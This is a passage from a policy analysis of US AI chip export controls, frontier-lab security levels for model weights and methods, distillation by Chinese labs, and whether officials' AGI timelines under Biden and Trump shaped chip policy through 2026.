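| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, except to serve customers; eight layers |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and thought companies would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it. The experts mostly agreed about the lowest two levels but disagreed sharply about the highest two. Some thought SL3 would keep out anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that had made stealing the weights a priority.

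Any company with a valuable model has a commercial reason to reach SL3, whatever its managers think about AGI, because criminals and competitors might steal the model. SL4 and SL5 cost far more and mostly add protection against governments. A government would probably reserve its best operations for stealing something that could change the balance of power. Beliefs about timelines should therefore affect views on whether a company needs SL4 or SL5 more than views on whether it needs SL3.

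### How well do the companies protect their models?

Anthropic strengthened its defences when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company's ASL-3 security standard, which is separate from RAND's SL3, should stop most attackers, but it excludes both states that specifically target Anthropic and about ten other groups with similar resources, according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure*. Anthropic also narrowed the standard that month. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, according to the company's policy history (Anthropic, 2026). RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so a company could meet Anthropic's standard and still fall short of SL3.

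Google DeepMind's planned security levels rise to about SL4 when AI does nearly all AI research without people. AI Lab Watch objects that the company calls these levels recommendations and gives no details that would make them credible.

Outside estimates put the leading companies at or a little below SL3. In a talk titled *Security*, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. She noted that no company publishes its level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the companies as broadly equivalent to SL3, and so not secure against states. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. Unauthorized use of a model is less serious than theft of its weights, because the developer can cut off a user.

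Anthropic itself thinks AI that speeds up research needs more than SL3 security. The April 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets a threshold at AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Beyond that threshold, Anthropic recommends that companies protect their models even from thieves backed by top-tier states, which it thinks would likely require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

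*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the doubling threshold. It based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. It didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but it was unsure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. If the outside estimates of security still hold, the leading companies are about one security level below what Anthropic recommends for AI like this.

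Anthropic doesn't promise to reach SL4 on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It has since started two ambitious research projects, at least partly to find new ways to keep out the best-resourced attackers.

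### Distillation

Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities from its answers, without access to the weights. In May 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models in bulk, and called the practice "systematic industrial espionage". OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had also condemned it.

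These accusers all compete with the Chinese companies or represent their competitors, but Anthropic also cites Chinese sources. An article in a state-owned outlet described distillation as a "back door" that China's laboratories depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher said the laboratories use it to avoid building their own supply of training data. This is good evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but it doesn't show how far behind they would be if they stopped.

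By May 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had published a memo on the problem, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that such distillation is illegal, which suggests current law leaves some doubt. It also wants the government to help companies share what they know about the accounts involved.

Better security for weights does nothing to prevent distillation, since a distiller uses the model as a customer would. But unlike theft, distillation usually produces a weaker copy, and Anthropic notes that it still takes a good deal of compute. A distiller must also be able to query the model. If the AGI-soon view is right, the most valuable model may be one that a company uses for its own research and hasn't released. A thief could steal that model's weights, but an outsider with a fraudulent account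 couldn't distil it.

Distillation is a bigger problem for the market-share strategy because each new foreign customer adds another account to check, and an American open-weight model lets anyone collect as many answers as they like.

### Stolen methods and the OpenAI intrusion

A company's methods for training models may be as valuable as the models. In June 2026 three security researchers used Anthropic's Claude to get into OpenAI's private code repository. Sources told The Wall Street Journal in September that the repository held "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets", according to Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*. The researchers reported the weakness to OpenAI on 24 June, and the company fixed it within 14 hours. The researchers worked for a small firm in India, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic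 model* (2026).

OpenAI had suffered a similar loss in early 2023, when an intruder stole details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, as ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reported.

The 2026 intruders meant no harm, and the reports describe access to methods and code, not to weights, which a company may guard much more closely. The intrusion is still worrying because it took so few people. RAND defined its levels on the assumption that a small team has limited skills, and AI may now give such a team abilities that only larger groups had in 2024. If so, a company that reached SL3 in 2024 could have since fallen below it, even with the same defenses.

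*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's framework to algorithmic methods and finds them harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are in code, documents, messages and researchers' heads, and an employee can give one away in a conversation.

They also report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a Chinese company eight months behind could steal the newer methods and train the same model with roughly half the chips. To cancel the fivefold American advantage in computing capacity that IFP estimated for 2025, it would have to steal more than a year and a half of progress, which is possible only if American companies are that far ahead in methods. Stolen methods can therefore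 weaken chip controls considerably, but probably not defeat them.

### Guard the models or give them away?

People who expect AGI soon tend to recommend hardened data centres, background checks on staff and much more secrecy. RAND's list of urgent measures is fairly modest. RAND asks companies to keep every copy of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, give fewer people access, watch for malicious insiders, and pay outside experts to test their defences. It thought companies could do most of this within about a year.

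People who define winning as market share have a reason to give some models away. A free model can attract users and programmers abroad who would not pay for the best American product, or whose governments don't want to depend on an American company's servers. Sullivan and Feldman say Washington has to choose between relying on closely controlled models and promoting open ones to shape what the world adopts. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no amount of security can make them secret again.

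But a company can publish a smaller or older model and guard its best one. The price-conscious customers Sacks had in mind don't need the frontier model, so the two camps conflict directly only over the most capable models. Chinese companies may be settling on the same compromise, since Anthropic says they now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for both stronger security and support for open models. It asked defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to help AI companies protect their work from hackers and malicious insiders. It also called for security standards for the data centres that run AI for the military and intelligence agencies, so that they could withstand attacks by the most capable states. It didn't require AI companies to reach any particular security level. The White House considered open models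 strategically valuable because they could become global standards in business and research. The plan asked the government to support them, but left each developer to decide whether to release its weights.

### What tight security costs

Security can slow research. RAND warns that SL4 requires sacrificing much more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Some of its experts insisted that only a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. To protect methods at the highest security levels, a company might also have to divide its researchers into separate groups and restrict their travel and communication, and they would probably discover less if they couldn't talk freely to each other.

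Suppose, using the invented numbers from earlier, that tight security slows an American company's research by a fifth. If AI doesn't speed up research, the company loses 2.4 months of progress a year, and preventing a theft does nothing for its lead by the end of the year. If AI doubles the pace, the company loses 4.8 months to the slowdown but would lose 12 to a theft. Security is then worth it only if it reduces the chance of a theft that year by more than 40 percentage points. To justify the slowdown, even someone who expects AGI soon needs to believe that a theft is fairly likely and that the defences would work. RAND's experts couldn't agree on whether defences would work against a top state.

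The result would change if security slowed research less. RAND suggests software that lets researchers work with a model without being able to copy it, which would protect the weights with less loss of productivity. Such software would do much less to protect methods, because researchers have to understand methods to improve them.

The same difference affects hiring. American AI companies employ many researchers from abroad, and government-standard background checks would probably exclude some of them and discourage others from applying. If only a few dozen people have access to the weights, a company can vet them and hire everyone else as before, but protecting its methods from a state requires vetting a large part of its research staff. With vetting that broad, the United States could lose some of the talent that produced its lead, and some of those researchers might go to work for Chinese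 companies.

A company that adopts such security alone also risks falling behind its competitors. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that real assurance would require SL5, but that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt it alone, partly because less careful companies would press ahead. The government could remove this disadvantage at home by requiring the same security of every leading American company, but Chinese companies would not be bound by the rules.

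Secrecy also concentrates power. If only a few dozen people can reach the most capable model in the world, outsiders will struggle to know what those people are doing with it. Sullivan and Feldman note that in the most dangerous of their eight worlds, Washington might have to choose between putting development in a single organisation, which is easier to guard, and keeping several laboratories in competition. Anthropic recommends internal security controls that even a company's chief executive can't get round. These might stop an executive from misusing a model, but they would be a weaker check on the government, whose help companies would probably need to build defences at SL5.

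## What did senior officials believe about AGI under Biden and under Trump?

The two administrations only partly fit the hypothesis. Several of President Biden's advisers took AGI seriously and restricted chips, while several of Trump's advisers dismissed the idea of imminent AGI and loosened the restrictions. But Biden's first controls came out before ChatGPT, and the Trump administration tightened its own rules in November 2026, two months after Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

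Few of these officials gave a date for AGI, and even fewer defined it. Some spoke freely only after leaving office, which makes it hard to know what they believed when they made their decisions.

### What Biden's advisers expected

Ben Buchanan, Biden's White House special adviser for AI, avoided forecasting AGI when he spoke at CSIS on 9 December 2024, six weeks before he left office. In the transcript, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he describes a shift from AI that does one task to general-purpose systems that do many, "without getting into the AGI discussion". He thought these systems had tremendous value for national security "even if they're not general intelligence". A recent presidential memorandum had told the defence and intelligence agencies to adopt them faster. He expected Trump's team to share aims such as keeping China from building the technology on its own.

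He said more after he left government. In March 2025 he told Ezra Klein of The New York Times that he expected extraordinarily capable systems within a few years, quite likely during Trump's term. He didn't love the term AGI, which usually means a system that can do almost any cognitive task a person can. He wasn't sure such a system would fully arrive within four years, but he expected something like it. He may already have held these views in December, when he was still in office and had more reason to avoid forecasts.

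In the summer of 2025, about six months after Jake Sullivan left office as Biden's national security adviser, Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, asked him how "AGI-pilled" he was. Sullivan replied that transformative AI within the next couple of years was a "distinct possibility" and that the government had to plan for it, as he said he had done in office. But he didn't think it was certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because very smart people disagreed about it.

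Sullivan used "AGI", "powerful AI" and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) almost interchangeably and defined none of them. He cared more about the technology's effects, and thought it would transform the economy, society and national security. He had read AI 2027, a scenario in which AI starts to automate AI research within a few years, and had phoned people to ask how accurate it was. Yet he found it hard to grasp ideas such as self-improvement leading to a "nation of geniuses in a data center".

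Sullivan wasn't confident that AGI would come soon, but he thought it likely enough to act on. Chhabra recommends much the same attitude to people who are unsure. Sullivan wanted to deny China the best chips and have the rest of the world run on American AI. He supported selling chips to the Gulf states under strict security standards, with a limit on the number so that the most advanced training stayed in the United States. He therefore held a frontier definition of winning and also valued market share, as Anthropic does.

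In September 2025, after leaving the government for Anthropic, Chhabra forecast transformative capabilities within three years. That is weak evidence of what he expected in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

Gina Raimondo ran the Commerce Department, which administered the chip controls for years, but she had much less faith in them than the people who designed them. In December 2024 she told The Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was a "fool's errand". She thought the United States would win by investing and innovating faster. That argument does not depend on when AGI will arrive.

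### Did AGI motivate the controls of October 2022?

BIS justified the first controls by citing China's military use of American chips. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Buchanan at CSIS, said Chinese procurement records showed that China had used the chips in its military systems, including to develop nuclear weapons and the means to deliver them. But he pointed out that an agency only has to state the reasons that give it legal authority, and can leave out others its officials had in mind. So he asked Buchanan whether officials had already been thinking about frontier AI.

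Buchanan said he had thought AI and computing power were important before he joined the government. As a professor, he had argued in Foreign Affairs that computing power mattered more than data in the competition over AI. He named himself, Chhabra and Chris McGuire among the people who first pushed for the controls. They had noticed that the United States and its partners dominated the supply of the chips AI needs. He refused to say what the others had thought about frontier AI, because he hadn't discussed it with them. He considered the military facts indisputable and said "that's kind of all you need".

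If fear of AGI had been the group's main reason, its members would probably have discussed it. But Buchanan may have meant only that he never asked his colleagues to list their motives. McGuire recalls that officials in 2022 disagreed about whether the scaling laws would hold but all favoured the controls. This suggests that some of them expected very powerful models and that the policy didn't depend on that expectation being right.

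Some people in the White House had noticed language models before ChatGPT brought them to the public's attention in late 2022, so its release date is weaker evidence than it seems of when officials became interested in AI. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2020, and people who followed the field could see where larger models might lead. Sullivan told Labenz that demonstrations of AI systems had impressed him since early in his time as national security adviser, which began in January 2021.

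Critics of the controls see more of a connection with AGI. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by the AI policy outlet Transformer, argues that Biden's policy stemmed partly from fear of AGI and from a belief that the first country to reach it would dominate for good. It relies on a history in WIRED, which traced the key work on the controls to several people who had overlapped at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and at the White House science office. They included Buchanan, Chhabra and Jason Matheny. Matheny had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

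The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls to two ideas. One was "compute governance", a proposal from AI safety researchers to control AI by controlling the hardware. The other, which Sullivan had taken up, was that the United States could use its hold over certain supply-chain chokepoints against China. According to the essay, people who had worried in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI came to worry mainly about China and what it would do if it reached AGI first.

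These histories explain fairly well where the idea of restricting chips came from. They are less convincing on why Sullivan and Biden accepted it. Someone who has studied the risk of human extinction can also worry about Chinese missiles, and it would have been easier to persuade a president with the missiles. Transformer's own chronology points the same way. It says that belief in short timelines, sudden takeoffs and a decisive advantage for the winner became popular in Washington after ChatGPT came out, and therefore after the first controls. (The article also says that the October 2022 controls covered model weights, but BIS first controlled those in January 2025.)

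The Cairo Review makes one argument that could make the military explanation look like a pretext. It says that all the Chinese companies building the most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection with the army. If so, it is unclear why Washington restricted sales to the whole country. Sullivan answers that China deliberately ties its technology companies to its armed forces, so the United States can't sell chips for one purpose and prevent their use for another. The two claims only partly conflict, because a Chinese weapons laboratory might buy the same chip as an online shop, and an American exporter would struggle to tell which would end up with it. That difficulty is enough to justify a national ban, whatever one thinks about AGI.

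Labenz, by contrast, complained that supporters kept changing their reasons for the controls. In his account, they first said the controls would keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons, then that they would stop China from building frontier models. By 2025, some hoped only that the United States could run ten times as many AI workers as China. If supporters find a new reason each time an old one fails, they may have wanted the policy for some other reason all along.

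Sullivan replied that the reason had always been that the United States shouldn't supply a serious competitor with something it needs to gain a military advantage. He called the policy "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a small number of technologies. But he said language models "made us think differently about what exactly is inside the yard".

His account seems the most plausible. In 2022, the case for the controls probably rested mostly on China's military and the general importance of computing power. Some of the people who wrote them also expected very powerful AI, but they didn't need to persuade everyone else of that. As language models improved, AGI became a larger part of the reasoning. Transformer cites a January 2025 Axios report that every background conversation with Biden's top officials came back to beating China in AI.

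The rules BIS issued that month fit this pattern. They covered the weights of closed models only above a training compute threshold that few if any models had reached. Such a rule makes much more sense if officials expected the next few models to be far more dangerous than the last. Officials who cared only about Chinese weapons laboratories would have had little reason to write it.

Buchanan, Sullivan and McGuire were all defending their own record. They had a reason to play down the role of AGI, because the controls look sounder if they never depended on a disputed forecast. However, by December 2024 they could also have claimed to have foreseen the rise of frontier AI. Allen more or less invited Buchanan to claim this for the whole group, but Buchanan claimed it only for himself.

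### What Trump's advisers said in 2025

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he was there to discuss AI's opportunities rather than its safety. He expected AI to make workers more productive rather than replace them, which is close to the normal-technology view. In the same speech he promised to protect American chips from theft and misuse and to keep adversaries from gaining dangerous AI capabilities. Vance seems to have seen no conflict between an optimistic, gradual view of AI and strict controls, three months before Huang began arguing publicly for exports.

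Vance then showed some interest in the opposite view. In May he told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he had read AI 2027, though he didn't endorse its dates. Douthat asked whether the government might have to pause AI development, and Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. At the time the administration had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and was abandoning Biden's diffusion rule, so its export policy was getting stricter towards China and looser towards most other countries.

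Among senior officials, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan most clearly rejected the idea that AGI was imminent. Sacks did so in his "Goldilocks" post of August 2025. Transformer reports that Krishnan called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Neither gave his own date for AGI. Both wanted the world to run on American technology, and Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to push China into making its own.

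The order of events weakens what looks like strong evidence for the hypothesis. The administration decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 again before GPT-5 appeared in August, so GPT-5 can't have been the reason. Sullivan was already criticising the decision on The Cognitive Revolution about a week after the AI Action Plan came out in July. Sacks wrote his post after GPT-5 appeared, but he may have held the same view for months. It's also possible that he and others wanted the sales for different reasons, such as slowing Huawei, and later saw GPT-5 as a good argument for a decision they had already made.

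Not everyone in the administration agreed about AGI. Dean Ball, who advised the White House science office from April to August 2025 and helped draft the AI Action Plan, took it seriously. Yet the plan made exporting the full American AI stack a national aim. Sullivan liked much of the plan, including its sections on staying ahead of China and denying it high-end compute. He objected mainly that the H20 decision contradicted the plan. This suggests that its drafters' beliefs mattered less than who could persuade the president about a particular chip.

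It is harder to tell when Michael Kratsios, who ran that science office, expected AGI to arrive. In September 2025 he told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI, but people with very different AGI timelines could share that view.

### The camps of 2026

On 14 September 2026, Trump wrote on his social network that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). He added that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The post came after Amodei had called for a slowdown and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about human extinction.

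The posts don't show when Trump expects AGI, if he has a view. Someone could expect superintelligence next year and think it will be perfectly safe, or be sceptical about AGI and still fear what criminals will do with ordinary AI.

Three weeks later Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) explains that he had been trying to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", so the name doesn't show that he had changed his mind. Government documents now use "SI" where they used to write "AI", so mentions of superintelligence in them don't show that the administration has adopted the AGI-soon view either. In his announcement, Trump wrote that "many say" the technology is bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet. Someone with the normal-technology view could agree, since the Industrial Revolution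 took decades.

Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force and has taken over the role of AI czar that Sacks held in 2025. The force reports to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. The force has 120 days to do its work, a period that would end around the start of February 2027 if the count began with the announcement.

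Its members disagree with one another, and so does the rest of the administration. The table combines the positions that Raw Story relays from The Atlantic with those in the Axios report *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

| Person | Post in autumn 2026 | Reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff | Open to some oversight of AI companies |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Open to some oversight |
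| Howard Lutnick | Commerce secretary | Wants the government to stay out of the way |
| David Sacks | No longer AI czar, but still influential | Wary of new regulation and of any slowdown |
| Emil Michael | The Pentagon's chief technology officer | Wary, like Sacks |
| Pete Hegseth | Defense secretary | Cut ties with Anthropic, which wouldn't drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous killing |
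| Scott Kupor | Director of the federal personnel office; co-chair of the force | Thinks fixed rules would soon be out of date |
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence; head of the force | Expected to bring the factions together |

The reported disputes are over regulation. Wiles and Bessent encouraged a voluntary process in which the Commerce Department reviews new models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have put top models through it. Sacks and Michael worry that new rules would reduce competition among the leading companies or slow model development. Neither report gives an AGI date for anyone in either camp.

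A person could be on either side of the split whether they expect AGI soon or not, so we can infer very little about when Bessent expects AGI from his support for some oversight. Someone who expects AGI soon might want the government to inspect each new model, or might oppose inspections because a delay could let China reach AGI first. Someone who expects slow progress might see no need for inspections, or might want them because existing models already help hackers.

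It also doesn't show that he has given up on racing. According to Transformer, Bessent has written that the danger to AI safety is that another country, rather than the United States, will set the world's standard. Transformer also reports that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, which Bessent was leading. Kupor told Curi there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the point that "we need to win", but he didn't say what winning would consist of.

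According to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026), the force has so far looked mainly for ways to make AI companies behave responsibly under existing law. Kupor suggested it might recommend dividing AI regulation among several federal agencies. Either approach could change how American companies release their models without affecting which chips China can buy.

### Did any of this reach chip policy?

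The best candidate is the rule of 16 November 2026, which limits Chinese companies' remote access to American chips. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

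This might suggest that Bessent's camp had taken chip policy away from Lutnick's. Bessent runs the Treasury, and Lutnick runs the department that normally writes such rules. Some of the rule's language would also suit Amodei. The rule, as quoted by Johnson, aims to make it harder for companies from China and other "countries of concern" to use American chips "to train advanced SI models".

The details only partly fit that aim. The rule now covers a data centre anywhere in the world if it provides such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. By Nvidia's published specifications, that is about 760 H200 chips. The largest American training runs were already using around 100,000 chips when Harithas wrote about them, so the rule covers far smaller customers than anyone racing to build AGI. A low limit makes it harder to assemble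 a large training run from many small rentals. BIS also adds together the chips in linked data centres that work as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

But the rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. This exemption makes more sense if the officials who wrote the rule were mainly concerned with advanced models than if they aimed to hurt Chinese business in general.

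But the same rule abolished the export classification that Biden's officials had created for model weights. If its drafters had adopted the AGI-soon view as a whole, they would probably have kept that control or written a better one. They also left Nvidia free to apply for licences to sell H200s directly to China. The rule mostly extended existing limits on buying chips to renting them. Officials could have many reasons to close that loophole, including annoyance that Chinese companies were getting round the law.

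Politics explains the timing of the BIS rule at least as well as AGI does. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, notes that people were predicting intense scrutiny from Congress. BIS issued the rule without first asking for public comment, a procedure that agencies often reserve for emergencies. The text runs to 132 pages, though, so officials had probably started work before the political pressure arose. That pressure may explain why they published the rule that week, but it is less likely to explain what they put in it.

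Most of the large changes in policy followed a change of personnel. None of this evidence shows that an official came to expect AGI sooner and then decided to restrict chips. Trump's team had different business allies, ideas about trade and beliefs about AGI from Biden's, so comparing the two administrations can't show which of these differences mattered most. When Clayton replaced Sacks as AI czar, Sacks hadn't necessarily changed his mind.

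Between April 2025 and November 2026, Trump stopped sales of the H20 chip to China, allowed them again, approved the better H200 and then restricted remote access. He has not described any change in his beliefs about AGI that would explain any of these decisions, which suggests that his chip policy can tighten or loosen without one.

Sullivan comes closest to the pattern the hypothesis predicts. He held the same job before and after ChatGPT's release, and he says language models changed his view of which technologies to protect. The controls became stricter over the next two years. Because he had supported them before his view changed, his growing concern about AI can explain why they expanded but not why they began.

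## Did AI progress in 2025 and 2026 change anyone's position?

People had many reasons to revise their AGI timelines in 2025 and 2026. A cheap Chinese model alarmed investors, OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many of its users, and some well-known forecasters moved their predictions to later dates. Then AI got much better at programming and at finding security flaws, and by the end of 2026 it was solving famous problems in mathematics. If timelines shape people's views on chip policy, news of a slowdown should have increased support for chip exports, and news of faster progress should have increased support for blocking them.

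People can also have good reasons to keep their position when their forecast changes. In the invented example from earlier, denial was worthwhile for anyone who thought the chance of AGI arriving in the critical window was above 20%. Someone whose estimate drops from 60% to 40% after a disappointing model should still support denial. The news is therefore a better test of people who were near the threshold, or who said their policy depended on a forecast.

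### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The model gave evidence of how easily China could catch up, but little evidence of when anyone would reach AGI. Within about two weeks, commentators were using it to argue for opposite policies. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding China up, because its engineers were finding ways to do more with limited computing power. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) concluded that America needed smarter controls.

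Amodei thought R1 made the controls "even more existentially important". He thought it made China look closer than it was, partly because costs were already falling and partly because developers had recently added a second stage of training. In this stage, a model practises on problems such as mathematics and coding and learns from its successes. Because the method was new, spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so any company with a strong base model could make a good reasoning model. Amodei expected this period to end quickly as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. He also wanted the government to ban exports to China of Nvidia's H20 chip, which were still legal. DeepSeek reportedly owned some H20s.

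Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's CSET also thought it was too early to judge the controls. He said they had cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15% so far and might need another year or two to have their full effect (Meyer, 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*). Both he and Amodei expected the gap in computing power to grow.

David Sacks's estimates are a rough check on whether the American lead grew with it. In January 2025 he put the lead at three to six months (Fox News, *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*). By June 2026 he put it at six to nine months (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). These are one man's guesses, and the lead could have grown for other reasons, but supporters of the controls would have predicted a growing lead.

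Sacks used both estimates to argue against regulation. After R1, he said Trump had been right to rescind Biden's AI safety rules, because he thought they had held American companies back while China had nothing similar. Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules of its own. In 2026, Sacks warned that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead.

Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" but also saw a benefit, since companies might not have to spend as much. Lawmakers and technology companies asked him to tighten the chip controls, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). McKay reported in *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls* that Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, suggested stronger controls at his Senate hearing.

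In April the administration stopped sales of the H20. R1 may have contributed to that decision, because it drew attention to the chips that Chinese companies could still buy legally. But the administration allowed the sales again that summer, although R1 was still as impressive as it had been in April.

R1 doesn't seem to have changed anyone's AGI timeline either. Amodei kept his forecast of 2026 or 2027. He told ChinaTalk the change was that "there's a new competitor" among the companies able to train such models.

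### GPT-5

GPT-5 is a better test of the hypothesis because people took it as evidence about AGI itself. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, and according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, it performed about as well as o3 and ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI already offered. In his "Goldilocks" post that weekend, Sacks called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*).

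Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, said that "tons of people who barely use AI" were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure. The Financial Times cited analysts who said that Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had therefore switched its focus to spreading American chips and models. Such a switch would fit the hypothesis, but the H20 decision and the export programme came before GPT-5, and the decision to rescind the diffusion rule came as early as May.

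Zvi Mowshowitz saw GPT-5 as a new talking point for people who had already chosen their policy. The model could not have caused that choice, he argued in *GPT-5*, because "causation doesn't run backwards in time."

Sacks's remarks in May support this. He told an investment forum in Riyadh that Biden's rule had "literally restricted the diffusion or proliferation of American technology all over the world". He thought there was no risk of chips ending up in the wrong hands through exports to a friend like Saudi Arabia, and that people had misunderstood how easily that could happen, according to the radio station 102.7 WBOW. Neither argument depends on when AGI arrives. Sacks also expected AI to advance quickly. On the *All-In* podcast that month, he predicted that models, chips and data centres would each become 100 times more powerful in about four years, for a combined millionfold gain.

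The administration's other actions in May suggest that it already wanted market share before GPT-5 was released. When BIS announced the end of the diffusion rule, it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips probably violated American export controls, according to CSET. Together, these actions made it easier to buy American chips and riskier to buy Chinese ones. The Council on Foreign Relations called the end of the rule a "fundamental pivot" towards spreading American technology and shutting out China's.

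GPT-5 could still have influenced later decisions. Trump approved sales of the much better H200 four months later, and officials who had stopped worrying about AGI would have had less reason to object. But there is no direct evidence of this, and Huang had been lobbying for the sales for months.

GPT-5 was also weak evidence of a slowdown. Sam Altman said that OpenAI could have made another giant model, but was short of chips and chose one that was cheaper to run. GPT-5's test results therefore couldn't show what a much larger model would have done. OpenAI had released several improved models since GPT-4, which made the final step to GPT-5 look small. Dean Ball, who helped draft the AI Action Plan, didn't think progress was slowing. He thought models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

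People who expected AGI soon mostly kept their predicted dates. At the end of August, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark still thought companies could build powerful AI by the end of 2026 and run many copies of it in 2027. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* argued that capabilities were still advancing fast, but predicted that policymakers would feel less urgency about preparing for transformative AI.

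### Longer forecasts and better coding agents

That autumn some people who took AGI seriously also moved their dates back. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought AI agents still lacked basic abilities, such as learning continually from experience. In November Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the *AI 2027* scenario, said his own estimate was now around 2030. It had been about 2028 when the scenario came out in April.

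Neither revision makes a strong case for selling chips to China. Kokotajlo's new date is still well before most people expect China to make enough good chips of its own. The later date may even strengthen the case for withholding chips, because those sold in late 2025 would have more time to affect Chinese models before AGI arrives. The implication of Karpathy's ten-year forecast is less clear. China may have replaced American chips by 2035, so someone who adopted his forecast would have more reason to reconsider withholding them.

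*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, early 2026) found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all shifted towards earlier dates over the previous five years, although some individuals had moved later. The central estimates from the markets and computing models were in the 2030s. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the estimate for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey.

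The survey can't show how researchers reacted to GPT-5, because they answered it in 2023. Its results also depend heavily on the question. When asked for the year machines would fully automate human labour, the researchers gave 2116. Sarma and colleagues found that changing a question's wording while keeping the definition the same can move estimates by 10 to 15 years. An official therefore can't learn much from comparing two forecasts without also comparing the questions.

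Then coding agents improved. These systems write programs, run them and correct their own mistakes, often for hours. METR rates them by the length of the software tasks they can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. It estimated at the time that GPT-5 could manage tasks of a little over two hours in August 2025, and that Claude Opus 4.5 could manage tasks of nearly five hours in November. The margins of error were wide, but progress didn't appear to have plateaued.

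Karpathy wrote most of his code by hand in November, and by December agents were writing most of it. This change doesn't contradict his forecast, since an agent can program very well and still lack much of what AGI requires.

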